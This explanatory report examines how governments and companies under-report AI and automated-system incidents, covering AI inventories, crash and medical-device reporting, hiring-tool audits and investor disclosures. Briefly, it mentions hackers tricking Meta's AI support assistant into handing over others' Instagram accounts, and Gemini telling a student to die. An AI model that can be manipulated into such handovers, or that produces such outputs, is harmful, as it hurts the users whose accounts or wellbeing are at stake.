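Government offices can classify the same tool differently. One Justice Department office classed PATTERN, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, as high-impact in 2025, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

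Which AI uses count as high-impact is still disputed. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants is unlikely to need the stricter safeguards. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), its inspector general called for better classification.

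The Department of Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop checked after the deadline, during a partial government shutdown. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

Hurricane Score is a risk score that can lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for an individual. In its 2024 entry for the system, the department described an established process for contesting an outcome. In the 2025 entry, it stated, without explaining the change, that the law precluded appeals. The department retired the system in July 2026.

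All this evidence concerns missing or unstable details. There is much less evidence on whether federal agencies leave systems out entirely. Das and Guha could compare the federal inventory with only one outside list. It had ten US records, and they matched one of them to the inventory.

### New York State

New York's first inventory is more clearly missing systems. Under a 2024 state policy, agencies must report AI that directly affects the public by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The inventory, published on December 30, 2025, lists 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies.

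Journalists for New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* compared the inventory with contract records and public announcements. They found several absences:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles has used facial recognition to detect fraud since 2010. It reported two other tools but not that one.
- The State Police use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, according to contract records. The state's homeland security department listed its own use of the service, but the police do not appear in the inventory at all.
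- The child and family services office had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers.
- At least seven county social services departments use AI chatbots.

Because the journalists were looking for undisclosed programs, their examples cannot yield a coverage figure.

Dru Rai, director of the state's technology office, told legislators the list was probably "smaller than it should be" and suggested that agencies might have withheld tools for safety or privacy reasons. The rules allow this, but it is unclear how many tools agencies withheld. The office later said it had given agencies more training and documentation. A spokesperson for one of the seven counties said the county had not taken part in the first round but would join the next.

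In an April 2025 audit, the state comptroller found inadequate guidance and "non-existent training", and predicted that the inventory would not identify every use of AI. The inventory's second edition is due on December 30, 2026.

### Australia

Australia asks agencies for a general statement about their AI use instead of an entry for each system. A government policy required most federal agencies to publish this statement on their websites by February 2025, covering where they use AI and what safeguards they apply.

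About six months after the deadline, Bello y Villarino and colleagues searched for statements from 224 agencies, using automated searches of agency websites, targeted Google searches and manual checks. Only 29 statements were easy to identify, and a deeper search raised the total to 101, or 45%.

Not all of the other 55% broke the policy, which recommends but doesn't require statements from defence, intelligence and corporate agencies. Some agencies may also share a statement. There were still many mandatory statements that the researchers could not find. They point out that the policy has no penalties and that no central list shows which agencies have complied.

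*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) has since gathered 101 statements into a public dataset. In February, the news site Region (2026) covered a report that recommended keeping the statements in one place, listing explicitly which agencies the policy binds, and imposing consequences on those that ignore it. The report also called for a stricter standard, so that an agency could not comply by publishing a statement with no meaningful information.

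### Wrongly omitted, exempt or out of scope

The omissions below have different causes, and only the first looks like a breach of a reporting rule.

| What is missing | Explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition at New York's motor vehicles department | The department did not respond to questions | Probably a wrongful omission, unless the state agreed to withhold it |
| Chinook in Canada's register | It may appear under another name | Unclear |
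| Technology at New York's criminal justice division | The state technology office decided that none of it met the definition of AI | Outside the definition |
| Statements from Australian intelligence agencies | The policy only recommends them | Not required |
| Police and migration systems in the EU's public database of high-risk AI | The AI Act assigns them to a non-public section | Exempt from publication |
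| Individual uses of Copilot at US federal agencies | Agencies report common commercial tools in a separate file, without describing each use | Outside the main inventory |

Definitions of AI can exclude simple systems with serious effects. Peljto and colleagues note that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines list linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of systems that are not AI. A welfare office could use either one to decide which claimants to investigate for fraud. A register that followed the guidelines might omit the fraud system but include a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

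Governments can also choose a narrow scope for a register from the start. According to Peljto and colleagues, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial uses and excluded welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

Officials are also concerned about the burden on agencies. In its 2025 memo on AI use, OMB said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and told agencies to match their risk management to the expected risk. The federal inventory form also shrank from 62 fields in 2024 to 36 in 2025. Among entries where agencies had to say who had developed a system, the share with a blank answer fell from about one in five to under 3%. However, the shorter form no longer included a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

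Security can justify withholding details, since a full description of a fraud detector might help people evade it. Security is a weaker reason for hiding how many systems an agency has left out. The US inventory includes 24 entries whose details agencies declined to give, so readers at least know those systems exist. New York could publish a similar count without describing the tools.

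## What happens when the law requires reports on cars, medical devices and hiring tools?

Australian agencies face no penalty for failing to publish an AI statement, but companies in the United States can be fined for violating any of three older reporting requirements. Carmakers must report certain crashes to the federal government, medical device makers must report injuries and malfunctions, and New York City employers must publish audits of automated hiring tools. These requirements differ in how easily a company can learn that it has something to report and how easily others can tell when it has failed to report it.

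### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order applies to named manufacturers and operators and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name.

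A company must report a serious enough crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The 30-second window matters because drivers often take control when they see danger ahead. Two US senators pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla's own safety statistics use a five-second window (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If a driver takes control ten seconds before a serious enough crash, Tesla must report it to NHTSA but can leave it out of the statistics it shows to customers.

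The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines as including press reports, customer complaints and lawsuits. A company cannot delay its report because it has yet to verify them. Failing to report on time, fully or truthfully can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

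NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, whereas California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act keep incident reports confidential. A carmaker may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The senators wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly did so.

The current rules date from June 2025, when an amended order took effect.

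| Situation | Before the amendment | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within one day and update on the tenth | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployment only | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only | Five days for both technologies | Five days, automated driving only |
| Minor crash with automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
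| Month with nothing to report | Company confirms this | No report |
| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both may have to report | One reports, unless the other has different information |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* give the reasons. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a noteworthy crash. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. NHTSA estimates companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

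Some of the paperwork helped NHTSA check companies' reports, though. Under the old rules, a company that concealed its only crash of the month also had to file a false statement that it had nothing to report, whereas now it can file nothing. NHTSA could also compare two reports on the same crash. Because the amendment narrowed the reporting criteria, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not by itself mean that there were fewer crashes.

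### What a carmaker can know

Many cars send data to their manufacturer over a mobile connection (telematics). Robotaxis usually have many sensors and good connections, so their operators can generally report a crash quickly and in detail. Crashes involving driver assistance are harder to track because most cars with this technology are privately owned. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

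Suppose two carmakers each have 100 crashes that meet the reporting criteria. One receives data from 90 of the cars and reports 90 crashes. The other's cars transmit nothing, but 20 owners call the company, so it reports 20. The first company looks far more dangerous because its cars are better at transmitting crash data. Both may have fully obeyed the order, because a company has to report a crash only after it learns of it. NHTSA warns readers about this problem. It also doesn't require companies to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so readers cannot calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

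Telematics can also fail in the worst crashes. Tesla says in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication system may prevent the company from capturing an event. According to the senators' letter, Tesla reportedly received no data from multiple fatal crashes in which the impact disabled the equipment.

A manufacturer that does hear of a crash may still not know whether driver assistance was on. The owner may not mention it, and some cars record little about it. The order requires a company to update its report when it receives new information, but not to look for more. Police and journalists often can't tell either, so there is no complete independent list to compare with the reports, and the size of the undercount is unknown.

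For some crashes, the mandatory report is a better source than press coverage. The trade publication Electrek matched Tesla's filings to crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. In one, a 23-year-old man died in Clute, Texas, when his Model 3 left the road and hit a park pool. Police described a possible medical episode. Tesla reported in its filing that driver assistance was verified as on and that the car was traveling at 104 miles per hour. Electrek could not find that speed anywhere else in the public record. A reference list compiled from the press coverage would have missed the connection to driver assistance.

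### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported its most serious crash on time but left out the worst part.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA's *Consent Order* and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describe what Cruise told the government:

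- On the morning of October 3, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but the part with the dragging failed to play.
- Later that day, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video. It also filed its one-day report, which left out the dragging even though the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".
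- On October 11, Cruise filed its ten-day report, which left out the dragging again.
- On November 3, Cruise filed an update that described the dragging for the first time.

Within a day, NHTSA therefore had a recording that contradicted the written account. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, however, discovered the dragging only after speaking with federal investigators, according to the law firm JNY Law. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had to ask for the full video and received it on October 19. The commission later ordered Cruise to answer for providing incomplete information and for making misleading public comments about their dealings.

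In June 2024, Claims Journal (2024) reported a CPUC penalty against Cruise of $112,500, the maximum allowed, based on $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November, it admitted to submitting a false report with intent to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, partly because Cruise had carried out and published an internal investigation.

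Cruise also filed incomplete reports on crashes other than the one in October. As part of its settlement with NHTSA, the company itself reviewed all its earlier filings and added details to four of them, which concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's dispute with Tesla is about timing. According to *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025), the agency opened an inquiry on August 19, 2025, into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most of the reports were due within one or five days. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. In its opening notice, NHTSA (2025) wrote that Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which the company said it had fixed.

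NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (October 2025) lists 123 Tesla crash reports that may have been late. They were easy to find because Tesla's own filings give both the crash date and the submission date. A long gap between the two doesn't prove a violation, since the deadline runs from when Tesla received notice of the crash. NHTSA therefore asked when Tesla first learned of each crash. It also asked about system outages, faulty communication modules in the cars and a backlog of older data that Tesla had searched.

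Tesla reported that it had learned of some of these crashes from data privacy requests, the National Transportation Safety Board and conversations with employees. Its automated detection had evidently missed them.

NHTSA could not use filing dates to find crashes that Tesla had never reported, so it relied on the press. In its letter, NHTSA cited an article in the *Independent* about a crash that killed four people and asked Tesla why it had not reported the crash. There may be a lawful reason, but the broad definition of notice makes it harder for Tesla to argue that an allegation in a newspaper or a lawsuit doesn't count as notice. Tesla had until November 21, 2025 to reply. No penalty appears to have followed so far.

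A separate investigation supports the concern about missing cases. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) deals with crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that impair a car's cameras. One was a fatal crash on November 28, 2023, which Tesla reported almost seven months later, on June 27, 2024. Tesla told investigators that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led Tesla to under-report crashes for part of the period. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In March 2026 the agency began a more detailed stage of the investigation, which covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

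### Medical devices

Carmakers know what counts as a crash, but a manufacturer of diagnostic software may not be able to tell when its product has contributed to harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. As with cars, the deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the event. Hospitals and other facilities that use devices have their own reporting duties, while individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, the study behind the AI Incident Database's single entry for thousands of surgical robot malfunctions, each report has fields for the event type, event date and report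 date, along with written descriptions of what happened and what the manufacturer did about it.

Researchers have trouble finding the reports that involve AI, which makes it hard to count failures of AI devices reliably. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several regulators' databases. The standard codes for naming devices do not show which devices use AI, so the researchers had to screen many records by hand and study samples of the rest. They also tried automated language analysis, but it was not accurate enough.

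The reports that researchers do find are often incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports on devices that use AI or machine learning and measured how often four important fields were missing. It counted a field as missing if it was blank or contained "No information", but accepted "Not applicable" as an answer, so its measure is lenient. Completeness varied significantly between fields, and the paper called the extent of missing data a significant concern.

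The study treats these gaps in filed reports separately from events that nobody reports. Unreported events may be a much larger problem for AI. Suppose an algorithm that reads chest scans misses a small tumour, and a doctor finds it a year later. The doctor must suspect the earlier scan, learn that software helped to read it, and decide that the software's mistake contributed to the delay. If nobody makes that connection, the manufacturer has nothing to report and has broken no rule. A mechanical device that breaks during an operation is much harder to overlook.

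All 943 reports are in the public database, so reports could be included despite an empty field. NHTSA's online form, by contrast, requires an answer to every question. Companies can still answer "unknown", but an analyst can then tell a company that lacked the information from one that skipped the question.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires companies to publish audit results rather than report harmful events. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates or staff seeking promotion, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Penalties start at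 $500 for a first violation.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, normally from records of the tool's past decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

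*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 audits in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and there is no list of those who should have published an audit. The share that complied is therefore unknown, though 19 seems low for a city with so many employers.

Imagine that a researcher visits the websites of four companies and finds no audit on any of them:

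| Company | What it does | Has it broken the law? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Staff read every application without software | No |
| B | Software sorts applications by date | No |
| C | Software scores candidates, and the company says its recruiters give the score little weight | Depends on how much the score really matters |
| D | Software rejects candidates automatically | Yes |

All four websites look the same. To tell the companies apart, the researcher would have to see how each one makes its decisions, and only the company and perhaps its software supplier have that information. A count of missing audits therefore isn't a count of violations, and the law's true coverage could be high or very low.

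The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can investigate, but an audit by the New York State Comptroller found that it had not used this power well. The audit was published in December 2025 and covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance templates, reports that the department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed.

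The 17 are potential violations, and the state auditors faced some of the same uncertainty as the imaginary researcher. Even so, city and state officials reviewed the same companies and reached very different results, so a city review that found no violations was weak evidence of compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the accuracy of the department's reviews and its handling of complaints.

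Complaints are a poor way to find violations of this law, because an employer who ignores it also withholds the information that might lead someone to complain. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and applicants often did not know that software had screened them.

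The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Other places are also adding rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### Detection, triggers and the cost of silence

| | Automated cars | AI medical devices | Hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company finds out | Telematics, owners, lawsuits, the press | Mostly from hospitals, doctors and patients | It already knows what software it uses |
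| What triggers the duty | A crash that meets listed criteria | Harm or a malfunction that someone links to the device | Use of a tool that the employer considers covered |
| What outsiders can see | Often the crash, seldom whether the system was on | Often neither the error nor the software's role | Usually nothing |

Automatic detection helps most where companies would otherwise depend on someone to contact them, as with driver assistance. It would add little to Local Law 144, because employers already know which tools they have installed. That law lacks a trigger that outsiders can verify. Police, tow-truck drivers and insurers can confirm that an airbag deployed, whatever the company says. Under Local Law 144, the employer is the first to judge whether a score "substantially assists" a recruiter, which is a matter of opinion.

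A large fine doesn't help much if nobody notices the omission. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in total over one crash, but regulators had a video to compare with its reports. Local Law 144's first penalty is small enough that some employers might risk it rather than pay for an audit. The odds of detection have also been low, and a higher fine wouldn't change them.

A law can make missing disclosures easier to detect by requiring a statement from everyone it might cover. NHTSA's old monthly confirmations did this for cars. In New York, an equivalent rule would make every large employer post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Company A could sign in a minute, while Company D would have to publish its audit, lie in writing or visibly break the rule. Company C could still sign based on its own reading of the law, but the city would have a list of such claims to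 check. The extra work would fall mostly on employers with nothing to disclose, and NHTSA cited this kind of burden when it cut back its own reporting rules.

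## How often do companies tell investors about their AI incidents?

Companies listed in the United States must disclose an AI risk in their financial filings only if it would matter to someone deciding whether to invest. A carmaker, by contrast, must report a serious crash to the US road-safety regulator even if the crash costs the company almost nothing. Two studies from late 2026 compared financial filings with the incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* found that in half of the cases, the company never disclosed the kind of risk involved, before or after the incident. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) found that companies identified the incident itself in just over 1% of cases.

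### What "material" means

Listed companies file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and short notices of significant events (Form 8-K) with the SEC. A rule called Item 105 requires them to describe their material risks in a section headed "Risk Factors".

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of "material" from two Supreme Court cases. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and its likely size. A one-in-ten chance of a $2 billion fine could therefore be material even when a guaranteed $1 million repair bill is not.

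The size of the company matters too. Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and its operator pays $2 million to settle the case. If the operator's sales were $10 million a year, investors would want to know about the settlement. If Alphabet paid the same amount, few people would change their minds about its shares, although the injury is just as bad. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it could cost the company money, such as through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers.

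According to figures cited in *Whose Risks Count?*, the share of S&P 500 companies that called AI a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

### Matching incidents to warnings

*Whose Risks Count?* started with 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. It excluded 6,771 incidents because they involved no company that files with the SEC, and another 329 because they lacked a suitable filing either before or after the incident. That left 1,901 incidents.

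The researchers then sorted both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and security weaknesses. For each incident, they checked whether the company's filings already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began. They also checked whether its next annual or quarterly report did so, or whether the company had reported the incident in an 8-K or similar notice. If several companies were involved, a disclosure by any one of them was enough. There were four possible outcomes:

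| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posted an unintelligible image as a story of its own |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems reportedly kept collecting data on under-18s |
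| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital |

Companies disclosed some types of risk far more often than others. The researchers grouped some of the 24 risk types into "system failures", in which a system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack, and "social system harms", which damage the information people share, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of the 796 system failures, but for 2% of the 169 social system harms. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings before and after the incident did not disclose that type of risk.

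Some companies warn about many types of risk and others about few, so some warnings will match incidents by chance. To see how many, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year and repeated the matching 1,000 times. Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms, compared with 54% and 29% in the shuffled data. Much of the high figure for system failures could therefore come from companies that warn about many types of risk, but chance cannot explain the near-total lack of warnings about social system harms.

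The gap also exists within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures but none of its social system harms. Microsoft's figures were 60% and zero.

The 2% figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks, though. With seven broad groups instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms missed falls from 98% to 58%, a much steeper drop than for incidents overall. The researchers prefer the 24 types because the broad groups combine very different problems. For example, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers would count as a warning about damage to the news media. Even if any mention of an AI harm counts as disclosure, companies missed a larger share of social system harms than of system failures (33% compared with 20%).

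### Generic warnings

Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first six months of 2026, mainly because the number of disclosed incidents rose, from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026. The number of missed incidents stayed at about 25 to 35 per quarter.

A company can be counted as disclosing a risk with very little text. One sentence in Alphabet's January 2024 annual report listed harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, intellectual property infringement, defamation, data privacy and cybersecurity as possible risks of its AI work. That sentence counted as disclosing six of the 24 risk types. When Gemini told a student to die that November, the incident therefore fell under a risk Alphabet had already disclosed. Alphabet's next annual report added violations of publicity rights to the list and changed nothing about harmful content.

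Two language models compared 94 covered incidents with their matching warnings to check whether such matches were meaningful. Each model classed the warning as describing the harm in 89 cases, but one classed 43 of those warnings as general statements about the company's AI or about a different system. Tesla's warnings were usually more specific because it had long told investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance features. Tesla had disclosed the risk type in advance for 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% for Alphabet and 41% for Meta.

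Companies' own incidents seem to have had little to do with the increase in warnings. The researchers counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of risk. The company had experienced an incident of that type in the previous 12 months in only 6% of these cases. Of the new disclosures, 94% came in 2023 or later, which suggests that companies were responding to the general attention to AI after ChatGPT's release.

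Filings rarely changed much after an incident either. After 45% of the 845 covered incidents, companies left the relevant passage unchanged, and after another 44% they edited it without adding anything about the risk. In April 2026, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into handing over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had warned in its January filing that its AI initiatives "may introduce" new vulnerabilities, and in its April 30 filing it wrote that they "have introduced" them. It also added references to AI agents but did not mention the stolen accounts. Meta may not yet have known how serious the problem was.

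Across all 1,901 incidents, companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

### Reports of the incident itself

Chincholikar and Chawla looked specifically for these reports. They began with 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026, and could link 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the 8-Ks, 10-Ks and 10-Qs that each company filed in the 12 months after the incident, and classified the most specific statement they found:

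- In 4 cases, the filing identified the incident.
- In 3 cases, it described a lawsuit or investigation that resulted from the incident, but not the incident itself.
- In 278 cases, it contained only general language about the same kind of technology or the same kind of harm.
- In 22 cases, it contained nothing related.

The general language was often a poor fit. In only 84 of the 278 cases did it match both the technology and the harm.

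Most of the incidents that companies disclosed had cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed its business of buying and selling homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for the restructuring of Cruise, the robotaxi company that US authorities penalised for its incomplete crash reports. In their filings, companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content and none of the 57 errors by generative AI.

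With so few positive cases, small changes in judgement can noticeably affect the count. A second coder disagreed with all three of the "legal consequence" classifications. After a review, the researchers decided that one of the three, about General Motors' OnStar Smart Driver, did identify the incident, which raised the count from four to five. They put the total for both kinds of disclosure at five to seven.

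They may also have overlooked some disclosures. As a check, they read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in full and found nothing their searches had missed. But a sample of 40 is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 7%, which is more than the 2.3% of incidents for which they found any specific disclosure. The true share could therefore be a few percentage points higher, though still low. They also did not search earnings calls, company websites or press releases outside the filings, so investors might have learned about some incidents there.

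### Why 50% and 1% are both right

Suppose the delivery-robot company writes in its annual report that its robots may injure pedestrians. A robot then breaks someone's leg, and the next report contains the same sentence. *Whose Risks Count?* would class the incident as covered, because the company had warned about that kind of harm. Chincholikar and Chawla would class it as not identified by the company, because an investor who read both reports would not learn that anyone had been hurt.

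The results form a scale from the loosest standard to the strictest:

| What counts as telling investors | Incidents that meet the standard | Study |
|---|---|---|
| General language about the same technology or the same harm, or anything more specific | 285 of 307 (93%) | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| The incident's risk type, in the next report or a notice about the incident | 944 of 1,901 (50%) | *Whose Risks Count?* |
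| General language about both the technology and the harm, or anything more specific | 91 of 307 (30%) | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| A report of the incident by the company | 33 of 1,901 (1.7%) | *Whose Risks Count?* |
| A filing that identifies the incident | 4 of 307 (1.3%) | Chincholikar and Chawla |

The last two figures are close but not fully independent, because both studies used the AI Incident Database. Both also share the bias of such databases towards large, well-known companies. Alphabet and Meta alone account for 167 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla examined.

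General warnings have become far more common since 2022, but Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies had become more likely to disclose particular incidents.

### Is the gap a breach of the rules?

The main objection to these comparisons is that a company need not disclose an immaterial incident. Both studies accept this. A company may have had no duty to report an incident missing from its filing, as with the robot collision in a private yard.

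The pattern of disclosures mostly supports the objection. Zillow and General Motors disclosed events that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Disclosures missed 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation in *Whose Risks Count?*. In most of these, someone else misused a company's system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bear the losses, and US law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. Company size may explain why Amazon had disclosed the risk type in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, since the cost of a warehouse accident is small compared with Amazon's revenue.

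But neither study measured what the incidents cost. A missed incident may have cost the company nothing, or a significant amount that it did not disclose. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a finding that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk, which suggests that at least some of the missing information matters to investors. Linking the missed incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices would be a better test, and the researchers suggest it as a next step.

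It is also unclear whether companies are more likely to disclose more harmful incidents in their filings. Chincholikar and Chawla found specific disclosures for 2 of 42 severe incidents (5%) and 4 of 215 limited ones (2%). Their study could reliably detect a difference only if the rate for severe incidents was about 13% or higher.

The law also treats silence differently from a misleading warning. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the information. The SEC can still act. Describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can be misleading. Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges of this kind over the misuse of user data, and Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million over a data breach. A company that warns that its AI "may" cause a harm it has already caused could face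 a similar claim, but courts disagree on how far that principle goes. Neither study assessed whether any particular filing was misleading.

The objection therefore protects companies from the charge that they broke the law. It doesn't make their filings a usable record of AI incidents.

### Annual reports in the UK

UK companies must also describe their principal risks each year, and under official guidance these descriptions should be specific to their own business. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies, mostly from 2020 to 2025. The share of reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

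Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports made a "substantive" risk disclosure, which the researchers defined as one that explains how the problem could arise and gives concrete safeguards, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that sets aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a certain date. Most of the other reports named a specific area of risk, such as regulation, but said little about what the company was doing about it.

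Companies almost never reported actual harm. The model flagged seven reports in the whole collection, but the researchers read the passages and found real incidents in only four. They did not start with a list of known incidents, so these figures don't show what share of incidents companies disclosed. Their test sample also contained no genuine report of harm, so it is unknown how many the model would miss. Still, the result is similar to the American one in that companies often warn that AI could cause problems but rarely describe a problem it has caused.

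Jaworski and Sutton offer several possible reasons for the vagueness. Annual reports may favour cautious language, or boards may not yet have the information to say more. Companies may also mention AI mainly to show regulators that they are aware of it, or avoid details that could be used against them in court. New rules could help if companies are being deliberately vague, but would achieve less if boards lack the information.

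### A separate notice for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues propose that the SEC add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K. They base it on a 2023 rule that requires companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The new item would cover AI failures with a meaningful effect on the business, such as a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, or the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. Companies would also explain each year how they manage AI.

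Companies file many 8-Ks about AI, but mostly to announce good news. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 such filings from November 2022 to September 2025, and a language model rated about two-thirds of those it could read as positive. Companies filed most of the 8-Ks about the effects of AI under a voluntary catch-all heading. A dedicated item would at least let investors and researchers find these disclosures in one place.

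Strauss and colleagues think the 2023 cybersecurity rule made reports faster and easier to compare. However, Chincholikar and Chawla point out that cyber incidents usually have clearer boundaries than AI harms, which may be diffuse and involve a developer, a user and a platform. A study cited in *Whose Risks Count?* also found that after the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, companies warned about cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, so the warnings became less useful for predicting later breaches.

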